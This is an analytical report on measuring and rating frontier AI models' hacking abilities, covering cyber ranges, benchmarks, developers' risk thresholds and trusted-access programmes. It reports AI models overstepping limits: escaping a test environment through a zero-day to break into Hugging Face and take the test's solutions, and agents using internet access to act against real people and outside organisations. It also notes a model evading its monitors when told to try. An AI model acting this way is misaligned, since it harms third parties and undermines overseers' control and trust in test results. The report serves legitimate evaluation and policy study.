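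where 0.45 is the chance that an attempt fails without being noticed. The figures are invented, but they show how a score from an unwatched network could greatly overstate the danger to a watched one.

Testers also can't assume that stealth improves along with other skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on Irregular's short tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models scored 52% and 51% on evasion. Irregular's suite has only 22 tasks across three subjects, so the evasion scores are based on only a handful of tasks.

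Human defenders would make these tests much more expensive. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. The median run took 15.4 hours, so keeping one analyst on watch through twelve runs of that length would take about 185 hours. The analysts would also learn how the model tends to behave, so the last run would be harder for it than the first. AI defenders would be cheaper, but the score would then depend on the defending model too.

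Internet access makes a test more like a real attack, but it also lets AI agents act against real targets. In August AISI disclosed that agents in a cyber evaluation had used their internet access to act against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In July OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment through a zero-day and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, where they obtained the test's solutions (PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*).

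### Industrial systems and unskilled attackers

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed almost nothing about its skill with industrial equipment. Epoch AI notes that a later version completed the range in three of ten attempts. That is evidence of some ability, but one range can't represent all factories and power stations, because their equipment varies widely. Plant operators are unlikely to offer their live controls for testing, because a mistake could stop a pump that people depend on.

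Measuring the help a model gives to an unskilled attacker requires people as well as a model:

help = success rate with the model − success rate without it

AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker. To measure this for beginners, a tester would have to recruit them, randomly assign some to use the model, and give everyone the same target.

Testers more often measure what a model agrees to write. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes 1,849 prompts that seek harmful help. The leading open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, gave a forbidden answer 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time. These rates help compare safeguards, but a beginner may not be able to use the answers. CSIS writes that less skilled criminals often fail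 to notice errors in AI-written code. It expects attackers of moderate skill to gain the most, because they can check a model's work but lack the staff to do all of that work themselves.

This may already be changing. In Zero Energy the models needed only a goal, so the user had little technical work to check. A beginner would still have to obtain a model without safeguards, set up its harness and turn the access into money. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported in August that cheaper models are improving too.

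### Finding unknown flaws

Epoch AI failed to find a hard enough benchmark for discovering flaws. This counts against the theory that commercial demand determines what gets tested, since many customers are buying discovery. The better explanation is that unknown flaws are poorly suited to testing. Testers can't calculate what share of the flaws a model found, and once a model has found a flaw and the maker has repaired it, that flaw can no longer serve as an unknown one in later tests.

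Epoch AI suggested that a private Anthropic benchmark based on OSS-Fuzz might come closest to filling this gap, although it also tests exploitation. Irregular's FrontierCyber, released in June, has since filled some of the gap. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of FrontierCyber's 226 challenges (38%), and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Sol had earlier been tested on a version with fewer challenges.

Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, but it solved more of the Hard ones (39%) than the Medium ones (30%). Neither model solved any at the top level, Elite, so the test still has room to separate stronger models. FrontierCyber is an imperfect measure of what a buyer of a code scanner needs, because some challenges can be solved with known flaws and a model that finds a flaw but can't exploit it gets no credit.

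### What a successful attack costs

The earlier sections counted what a real finding costs a buyer. The equivalent for an attacker is

cost per successful attack = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and every run succeeded, so a success also cost roughly $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run cost $429 and took 42.6 hours. Both dollar figures cover only model usage. A model that succeeds in three out of ten attempts would need an average of 3.3 attempts per success, and on a defended network some of the failures would alert the staff.

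AISI researchers have argued for reporting such costs routinely. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, two of them in cybersecurity, with far larger token budgets than usual. Newer models often gained more from the extra budget, so a test with a small fixed budget can miss much of the progress between generations. The researchers recommend publishing models' success at every budget. Results at small budgets show what poorly funded attackers could do, and those at large budgets show what a government could.

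In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) applied this idea to both attack and defence. They ran 16 models in the same harness, mostly with a spending cap of $2.10 per task. The attack tasks were 39 of Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks. The defence tasks came from BOTS v1, a competition published in 2017 by Splunk, which sells software for searching computer logs. Its 31 scored questions cover a defaced website and a ransomware infection at a fictional company. The model searches the logs, can pay for outside information such as a web address's past owners, and loses points if it needs hints. A perfect score is 10,300 points.

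| Model | Cybench solved | BOTS v1 points | Cost per 1,000 BOTS points | BOTS v1 points without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% | $2.98 | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 91.4% | $4.70 | 77.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 88.4% | $3.52 | 19.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% | $6.76 | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% | $5.79 | – |

Fable 5 scored zero on Cybench because it refused every task, so its score measures its safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about nine in ten tasks. Its score rose to 87.2% after OpenAI verified the testers' account, though Kassianik and colleagues caution that other things may have changed between the runs.

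Extra spending raised scores more on Cybench, which tests attack, than on BOTS, which tests defense. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% of Cybench when its spending was cut off at $0.80 per task and 86.4% at the full cap. The additional successes cost about four and a half times as much, on average, as the earlier ones. On BOTS, doubling the same model's cap to $4.20 raised its score by less than one percentage point. It searched more, but often after it had already missed the important clue. Opus 4.8 got the best BOTS score with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 at the lower cap.

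The published cost of $1.16 per solved Cybench task for GPT-5.5 is probably too high. It appears to be the total cost of three runs divided by the number of tasks solved in an average run. If so, the actual cost per solved task was about $0.39.

The last column of the table shows a bigger problem with the defence scores. Kassianik and colleagues removed the logs and every other tool, giving the models only the questions and the official answers to earlier ones. Opus 4.8 still earned 74.8% of the points, probably in part because it had read about this old competition in training. Fable 5 earned only 19.9%, so most of its 88.4% must have come from investigating. Fable 5 isn't necessarily the better investigator, since a model that remembers an answer has little to gain from the logs. But a security manager can't treat Opus 4.8's 93.9% as the share of new incidents it would solve.

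### Tests of defence

Microsoft's CTI-REALM tests an earlier part of a defender's work, turning reports about attackers into detection rules. A program applies the model's rules to logs from computers and cloud services, and the model gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well they work. Suppose a report describes intruders who copy password files with an ordinary administrator's tool. A rule that flags every use of the tool would catch them, but it would also raise many false alarms about legitimate use, so a good rule has to be narrower. The test does not cover decisions made after an alarm, such as whether to disconnect a machine that the business needs.

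Epoch AI's index includes no other defensive test, but Kassianik and colleagues list four other recent benchmarks for defensive agents, including SIABench, which covers sorting and investigating security alerts. *Artificial Analysis Cyber Index tests defensive AI security models* (Daws, 2026) describes another, released in September.

Companies also pay for tests of their defensive products. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos, which sell intrusion detection software, have joined a programme run by the British testing company SE Labs. The programme tests their products, not AI models, but it shows that a market for measuring defence exists.

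### Did the market cause the gaps?

Expense and danger are likelier reasons for the missing defenders than a lack of paying customers. AISI is publicly funded and has no product to sell, and in April it said it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Eight months later, Zero Energy had automatic protection but nobody to respond to incidents.

Some companies do pay for simulations of whole attacks, which Horizon3.ai and Method Security sell on customers' own networks. Staff presumably monitor some of these networks, so the results could be the best evidence of how AI agents fare against defenders. But customers have good reason to keep their weaknesses private, and Horizon3.ai regards its attack data as an advantage over rivals, so the measurements may exist without being public. Cloud Range, which sells training ranges, now offers a contained environment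 where companies can test AI agents in attacks and in the work of a security monitoring team (Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Range launches AI readiness framework for firms*).

Booz Allen has published results from a full attack, in which 18 models tried to break into a live network. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only Claude Mythos finished at first, but a cheap harness then let other models catch up. Booz Allen uses the results to argue for faster American investment in AI attack and defence, and it would be well placed to supply both. Sellers have also asked for harder tests. David Slater, a co-founder of Armadin, told Axios that new benchmarks should measure the cost of longer attacks and how quickly a model moves through a realistic network.

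The market is a more convincing explanation for the lack of tests with beginners. Security companies sell to professionals, who don't need to know how much a product would help an untrained criminal. That information is mainly useful to governments and to developers deciding on safeguards.

### Public ranges and classified tests

AISI's ranges are the main public contribution so far. The Last Ones, the company network that Mythos Preview completed in April, has a planned route, so AISI can give partial credit for each of its 32 steps. This makes the score informative even when a model doesn't finish, but the model may be following a path that a real company wouldn't have left open. Zero Energy has no planned route, so the test includes finding a way in, and the result is closer to a plain success or failure.

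Defended networks also matter for policy because OpenAI defines its Critical threshold partly in terms of attacks on "hardened targets". Testing a model on a range with weak defences therefore can't show whether it has reached that threshold.

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed national security agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the hacking ability of advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the framework was finished by its deadline at the start of August. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days of access to any model that meets the standard before they first release it to selected partners.

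PYMNTS reports that developers take part in the tests voluntarily and that officials told companies the tests would exclude open-weight models. That is a large omission if the tests are meant to show what attackers can use. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, refused none of the Cybench tasks and solved most of them. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to all models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

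The one advantage of keeping the tasks classified is that developers can't train on them, but outsiders can't find mistakes in them either. In October there was still no public definition of the models the executive order covers, and no published criteria for choosing the partners who get early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, check the assessments, and that government agencies keep the final decision.

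Even a secret test could affect sales. Kumesh Aroomoogan, who runs the startup ZeroDrift, told PYMNTS that once one bank asks whether a model has been through federal testing, the question will appear in every supplier's security questionnaire. Buyers would then rely on a test whose tasks and pass mark they are not allowed to see.

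## How a cyber risk rating decides who may buy a model

AI developers also set their own thresholds for cyber risk and publish them, at least in outline. A developer usually still sells a model it rates as high risk, but it spends more on safeguards and decides which customers may use the model's full hacking ability.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind count as dangerous

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two upper levels of cyber risk, High and Critical. It requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before OpenAI releases a High model. A Critical model also needs these safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

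OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given "only a high level desired goal".

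On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber risk rating for Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, based partly on Astra's perfect ExploitBench score and partly on attacks Astra carried out under expert supervision. Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine. In the newer version of ExploitBench, it found and used two zero-days that OpenAI had not known about.

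These results are strong evidence of the skill in the first condition, but OpenAI still had to judge whether a few products amount to "many" systems. Neither condition includes a score. AISI's Zero Energy result, published three months later, comes close to meeting the second condition, though nobody was defending that network.

Anthropic's main safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no cyber threshold. The July version sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the people relying on them, and for AI that automates research. Anthropic says it deals with cyber offence in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet a California law and which sorts abilities into tiers. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic wrote that models of this class "have reached a threshold where they present significant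 risks". The main policy does not include that threshold, so readers cannot use the policy to check whether Anthropic restricted Mythos at the right point.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treats cyberattacks as a form of misuse, alongside weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. It centres on Critical Capability Levels, and Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas in April 2026. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

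The same criticism applies to OpenAI and Anthropic. A group of OpenAI's leaders advises on its ratings and safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. All of these people work for the company that sells the model.

### What a Critical rating cost OpenAI

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, 27 days after it first warned that the model might be Critical. The rating delayed the sale and made it more expensive.

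OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists some of the delays and extra computing involved. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It also began to monitor Astra whenever the model used tools inside the company, not only in training and tests. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses.

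OpenAI slowed down partly because of the possible Critical rating and partly because two of its other models had broken into Hugging Face. The two-week pause began after the break-in. The monitoring of all Astra's tool use is easier to attribute to the rating, because OpenAI added it once it decided that Astra might be Critical.

When OpenAI tested attempts to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, the model refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI also uses automatic filters and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. The company expected these measures to interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work, including defensive security work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to try.

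Blocking requests for exploits can also hinder defenders. A security engineer who has just installed a fix for a published flaw may ask for an exploit to check that the fix works. By default, GPT-5.5 refuses such a request for a well-known flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. In an example from OpenAI, the refusal tells the user to apply to the company's trusted-access programme, so a safeguard that blocks possible attackers can also bring customers to the restricted service.

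### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak, and it has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, sorting vulnerabilities and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests and exploit development. Approved customers get fewer refusals, and those at the Red level can also use models that OpenAI has built for cyber work. The rules published by OpenAI differ by model:

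| Model | Public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access with separate approval |

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Since 1 October 2026, existing members have had to meet the same account rules. Red is open only to businesses, which go through stronger checks, and GPT-6 Cyber also requires a verified security setup. OpenAI gives no prices in its overview of the programme and says there that a purchase does not guarantee approval.

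At Astra's launch, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then extend advanced cyber work to Blue. It was still working on this after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the restriction still applies to many of the defenders it was meant to help, including any hospital security team that has Blue but not Red.

Customers may not resell Daybreak or build it into products for others. A startup that sells automated penetration tests must apply to a partner programme, described in OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, and OpenAI decides whether its work is a good fit. But OpenAI also sells Codex Security, which competes with some of these startups. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says this creates a new centre of power in the industry, because access to models is now a source of competitive advantage, along with talent, data and infrastructure.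 Counts of applications and refusals, with competitors listed separately, would show whether OpenAI uses this power against rivals.

### Anthropic's Glasswing, Fable and Mythos

Anthropic began with a much smaller group in April 2026, when Project Glasswing covered a limited number of defenders and companies that run critical software. At the start of June it added about 150 organisations, which brought the total to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*.

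On 9 June Anthropic split the next model in two, with Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for approved users. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The group determines whether Fable 5 allows, monitors or blocks the request, as SecurityBrief New Zealand reports. ("Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.)

Security teams outside Glasswing can seek access through the Cyber Verification Program. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and plans to expand the program in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Security teams can now apply for advanced cyber abilities on Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. Mythos 5 also began to power scans in Claude Security, which SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access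 to More Defenders* describes as a public beta for Claude Enterprise customers.

The prices come from Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* for the first three models and from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* for the last:

| Model | Released in 2026 | Who could use it at first | Price per million tokens read / written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Glasswing partners | Over $20 / over $100 |
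| Fable 5 | June | Everyone | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5 | June | Glasswing partners, US government, approved biologists | $10 / $50 |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Vetted organisations | From $8 / from $40 |

Mythos 5.2 is Anthropic's strongest model for cyber work, but Mythos models do not always beat the company's other models. With its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 outscored the older Mythos 5.1 on CVE Rediscovery (81.3% to 78.3%) and on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks (67.6% to 61.7%). That may be why the verification programme now covers the Opus and Sonnet models too. The cyber ability a customer gets depends on both the model and which safeguards Anthropic has switched off.

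### When a developer gains from a high score, and when from a low one

A high cyber score helps a developer sell a model to security teams, but it can also mean that the developer has to build safeguards, delay the release or turn customers away. Which effect matters more depends on how close the model is to a risk threshold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that each point on a cyber test brings in $2 million in sales, and that a model scoring 70 or more needs $30 million of extra safeguards. A model that scores 69 brings in $138 million. A model that scores 75 brings in $150 million, but the safeguards reduce that to $120 million, so its developer would be better off with a 69. The extra sales cover the safeguards only above a score of 84. A developer with a model between 70 and 84 therefore has a reason to test it less rigorously, while a developer whose model is well above or well below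 that range has a reason to push the score up.

The balance changes once a developer has built the safeguards. OpenAI had to create new protections for Astra but could reuse much of that system for GPT-6.2 Astra. If most of the $30 million is already spent, a high rating for the next model costs little, and the sales argument becomes stronger.

Anthropic has less reason to want a low cyber score, since no cyber score crosses a threshold in its main policy. But a reputation for danger can still hurt its business. After the June launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic complied by shutting down both models for every user worldwide. The government later lifted the restrictions, and when Fable 5 returned,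 Anthropic published more about its cyber safeguards.

Scores may be too low if a developer's models repeatedly land just below a threshold, if the developer uses a weaker harness for its risk tests than for the scores on its launch page, or if outside testers get much better results from the same model. XBOW reported something like this last case for GPT-5 in August 2025, when OpenAI had rated the model below High. But a plain harness is enough to explain that gap, and OpenAI's later behaviour is evidence against low scoring. In December 2025 the company said it would plan as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Two months later it rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

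Scores that are too high would leave different signs. Outsiders would get lower results with the same model and a comparable harness, or the developer would advertise comparisons that favour its model for reasons unrelated to skill. The product page for Mythos 5.2 makes such a comparison. It lists the model's 76.3% on CyScenarioBench in the same row as 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, although a note below the table says that each developer's scores come from different tasks. The 15-point difference is therefore poor evidence that Mythos 5.2 is the stronger hacker, though it may well be. Simula's analysts also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the best results in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because those results depend on private tests, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not sell. They add that such practices are common in the industry.

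The published record contains more signs of promotion than of concealment, partly because promotion is easier to see. If a developer stops a test early and leaves the missing points out of its system card, nobody outside the company would know to look for them.

### Is withholding a model a form of advertising?

When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, some people suspected a sales technique. Calling a model too dangerous to sell makes it sound impressive, and Anthropic could gain publicity while choosing prestigious customers for a scarce product. Fortune (2026) repeated a report that the company had privately warned senior US officials that Mythos made large cyberattacks significantly more likely that year. Such a warning would also promote Mythos as a hacking tool about as strongly as an advertisement could.

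The usual reply is that withholding a model is expensive, so a developer would do it only if the danger were real. This reply works only if a developer with a weak model would lose by doing the same thing. The calculation is

gain from withholding = value of publicity + sales to selected partners − general sales lost

Suppose temporarily withholding a strong model from general sale costs its developer $300 million in sales but brings publicity worth $200 million and $150 million from partners, for a net gain of $50 million. Withholding a weak model would cost its developer only $60 million in sales. With the same publicity and $20 million from partners, the net gain would be $160 million. On these invented figures, the weak model's developer benefits more from withholding because it has fewer sales to lose.

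Letting partners try the model can change the result. If they find that it is ordinary and say so, the weak developer's $200 million gain from publicity might become a $50 million loss from embarrassment, leaving it $90 million worse off overall. Anthropic's claim was therefore credible much less because of the lost sales than because it gave the model to organisations that could expose a bluff. Partners' reports are more reliable when they are free to publish bad results without the developer's permission, and a partner that hopes to keep its access has a reason to soften its criticism.

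Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model, Mythos Preview, for the nine weeks before Fable 5 appeared, though it lost less than it seems if it didn't have enough computers to serve everyone. From June it lost much less. Forrester cites Anthropic's figure that Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions, so customers can use the main product for almost everything. The losses are concentrated among security teams, some of which might move to a rival. Withholding only the cyber skill therefore loses Anthropic little revenue, and it is much weaker evidence of the model's strength than withholding the whole model was.

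The prices give mixed support to the advertising theory. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much as its successors, and Forrester called it the most expensive major model. Anthropic could charge its chosen partners that much, but a large model also costs more to run. Two months later, Anthropic charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, so customers paid nothing extra per token for the version with looser safeguards. That pricing would be strange if Anthropic had restricted Mythos to create a luxury product. Both models cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, which suggests Anthropic was charging for their general ability.

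Anthropic gives two reasons for the restriction. It wanted defenders to have time to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers got similar tools, and it lacked safeguards good enough for a general release. The second reason implies that the model should become widely available when the safeguards are ready, and Anthropic did release Fable 5 with new safeguards. But the timing is odd, because about a week earlier the company had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, its announcement of the early June expansion, that to its knowledge no AI developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release.

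A critic could conclude that Anthropic lowered its standard to start selling. A kinder explanation is that the company had asked for safeguards strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders work, and gave up some of the precision with Fable 5. Fable 5 blocks a good deal of legitimate security work, which is why Mythos 5 and the verification programme exist. I think this explanation is compatible with a commercial motive, since a company can sincerely fear misuse and still benefit from the publicity.

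### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a score that its maker lowered

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the training data, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot publicised the drop, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Both choices suggest that Moonshot did not believe a higher hacking score always helps sales.

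How much Moonshot gave up depends on the comparison. The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous Kimi model had scored only 33%, so anyone who upgraded still got a model far better at hacking. By announcing the cut, Moonshot also let customers know that it could build a model that scores 90.5%. The announcement advertised both restraint and skill, much as Anthropic's did in April, and Moonshot lost fewer sales than it would have by withholding the model.

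Moonshot had a practical reason to change the training. On 4 November it published the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it. After that it could not check users' identities, watch their requests or close their accounts, so access levels like Daybreak's would have been useless and any protection had to be built into the model. The weakness of Anthropic's approach is that Fable 5 keeps all of Mythos 5's hacking skill, so a user who gets past the safeguards can use it.

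Removing the material may not protect the public for long. As Zhuo and colleagues argued, a model that reasons well about code can still work out attacks, and an attacker can train an open model further. A useful experiment would be to train the public version of Kimi K3.1 Pro on hacking material and record how much it costs to get the score back to 90.5%. If a few hundred dollars were enough, removing the material would have protected people only from attackers who don't bother to retrain the model. If it took an expert team and months of computing, Moonshot would have found a safeguard that still works after a model is openly released.

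## Testing companies paid by the developers they assess

Developers decide for themselves how dangerous their models are, but they often hire outside companies to run some of the tests. The most prominent cyber testing company is Irregular, which tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI. In 2026, one of Irregular's test environments mistakenly gave models from four developers internet access, and the models broke into the systems of organisations that had no part in the tests.

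### Irregular and its customers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs. Frenkel reports in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* (New York Times, August 2026) that the company was founded in 2023, is based in Tel Aviv and has about 45 employees. Kovacs reported in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million (*Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*). Irregular's launch statement, *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, names Sequoia and Redpoint as the lead investors and gives annual revenue only as "millions". The investors apparently put in many times a year's revenue, so they must expect demand for this kind of testing to grow.

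Irregular works with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and, more recently, Meta, and with governments, including the UK's. It tests whether a model could carry out cyberattacks and whether the model can withstand attacks on itself, and it recommends safeguards. It also helps some of the same developers with their security, so it has more to lose by offending them than if it only tested their models. Its security work with Anthropic includes a paper on systems that keep data secret while a model processes it.

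Before a model's release, Irregular usually runs thousands of simulations or more on that model and on an older one for comparison. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published by Irregular, gives the usual turnaround as 48 to 72 hours, while Frenkel writes that tests can take days or weeks. The developer typically turns off the model's cyber safeguards first so that the test can measure everything the model can do, including what the safeguards would block. Some tasks are impossible, and for those Irregular scores the techniques the model tried.

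### CyScenarioBench and its scores

CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a long attack with many steps. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, the company's staff begin each scenario by studying a real intrusion and noting the attackers' decisions and the obstacles they faced. They turn these notes into an attack tree, a diagram of possible routes to a goal that shows what an attacker needs before each step. Then they build a new simulated company where those routes exist, so the model cannot succeed by remembering reports of the original attack.

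Suppose an attacker's goal is to read a customer database. The attacker could use an administrator's password or a flaw in an old web portal. The password might be in an internal document, or an employee might reveal it to someone with a convincing story. A model that tries the portal and fails has to detect the failure, go back and try another route.

In CyScenarioBench, Irregular simulates employees who answer the model's messages, some more cautious than others, and monitoring tools that react to the attack. In some scenarios, the model also has to pick out login details from a recorded meeting. The benchmark therefore covers deception and detection, which most benchmarks leave out, though only in simulation.

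Irregular can score a single task, a path of several steps or a whole campaign. Developers publish the share of runs in which the model finished the whole scenario, counting each attempt separately. Epoch AI collected the first five scores below from developers' documents in June, and Irregular published the two OpenAI scores in September.

| Model | Developer | Runs completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
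| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% | Irregular |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | Irregular |

Epoch AI asked Irregular whether the June scores were comparable across developers, and Irregular said they were. This is better than guessing from a table on a launch page, but outsiders cannot check the supplier's answer because they cannot see the scenarios. The answer also may not apply to later scores, given the note on the Mythos 5.2 product page about different tasks.

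Small differences in score also mean little. Irregular reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7 of 11 long scenarios, evidently counting any that it finished at least once. If the benchmark also had 11 equally weighted scenarios in June, each would be worth about 9 percentage points. The 7.5-point gap between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 could then come from a single scenario that one model finished far more often. The gap between Muse Spark and Mythos 5 is much too large to come from a single scenario.

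A model that scores 0% can still have some hacking skill. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Muse Spark explored its targets competently and sometimes broke into a first machine, but could not combine such steps into a full attack. The model also solved four of six hard or expert-level short tasks at least once. Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Muse Spark's successor has since completed one scenario, so the 0% score is out of date as a measure of Meta's models.

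Irregular acknowledges that simulated companies are simpler than real ones, that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse, and that the benchmark doesn't fully cover attacks by several cooperating agents. The last gap matters because ARTEMIS, the best AI system in the university network test, worked that way. Irregular also says the benchmark can help show how much a model would assist a beginner, but the published scores come from models working alone.

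### Fixed goals on real systems

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses real products instead of a simulated company. Each challenge has a fixed environment (the system under attack), objective (the harm the model must achieve) and configuration (the model's starting access, tools and budget).

One challenge takes place on a real phone. The model starts with control of an app that has no special permissions and must obtain a file from the phone's Downloads folder. Models have approached this much as a human researcher would. They listed the parts of the phone that are allowed to read the file, took apart the code of the most likely candidates, and looked for one they could trick into fetching it. A hidden string proves success, as in a capture-the-flag task.

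Irregular also records partial progress. A web browser has no legitimate way to find out which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the reasoning of a model that should be confined to the browser, the model has very probably got past one of the phone's protections, even if it never reaches the objective.

Nobody planted these flaws, so Irregular has to estimate how hard each challenge is. Before running any model, it considers factors such as how thoroughly experts have already searched the code, how many flaws an attacker would probably have to combine, and how strong the defences are. For phones and other devices, it starts with the difficulty of the most similar software and multiplies it to account for how the attacker gets in, the attacker's objective and the device's settings. It then places the challenge in one of four difficulty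 bands, from Easy to Elite.

After the run, Irregular compares its difficulty estimate with what the model did. If it rated a database Hard because experts had examined the code for years, but the model got in through a carelessly chosen setting, the success shows less skill than the rating suggests.

This second step is needed because the predictions fitted GPT-5.6 Sol's results even worse than GPT-6 Astra's. Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard. But correcting difficulty afterwards risks circular reasoning. If a challenge were rated easier simply because a strong model had solved it, the records would understate the model's achievement. Irregular reduces this risk by judging the techniques the model used, and experts review the cases that a program cannot settle.

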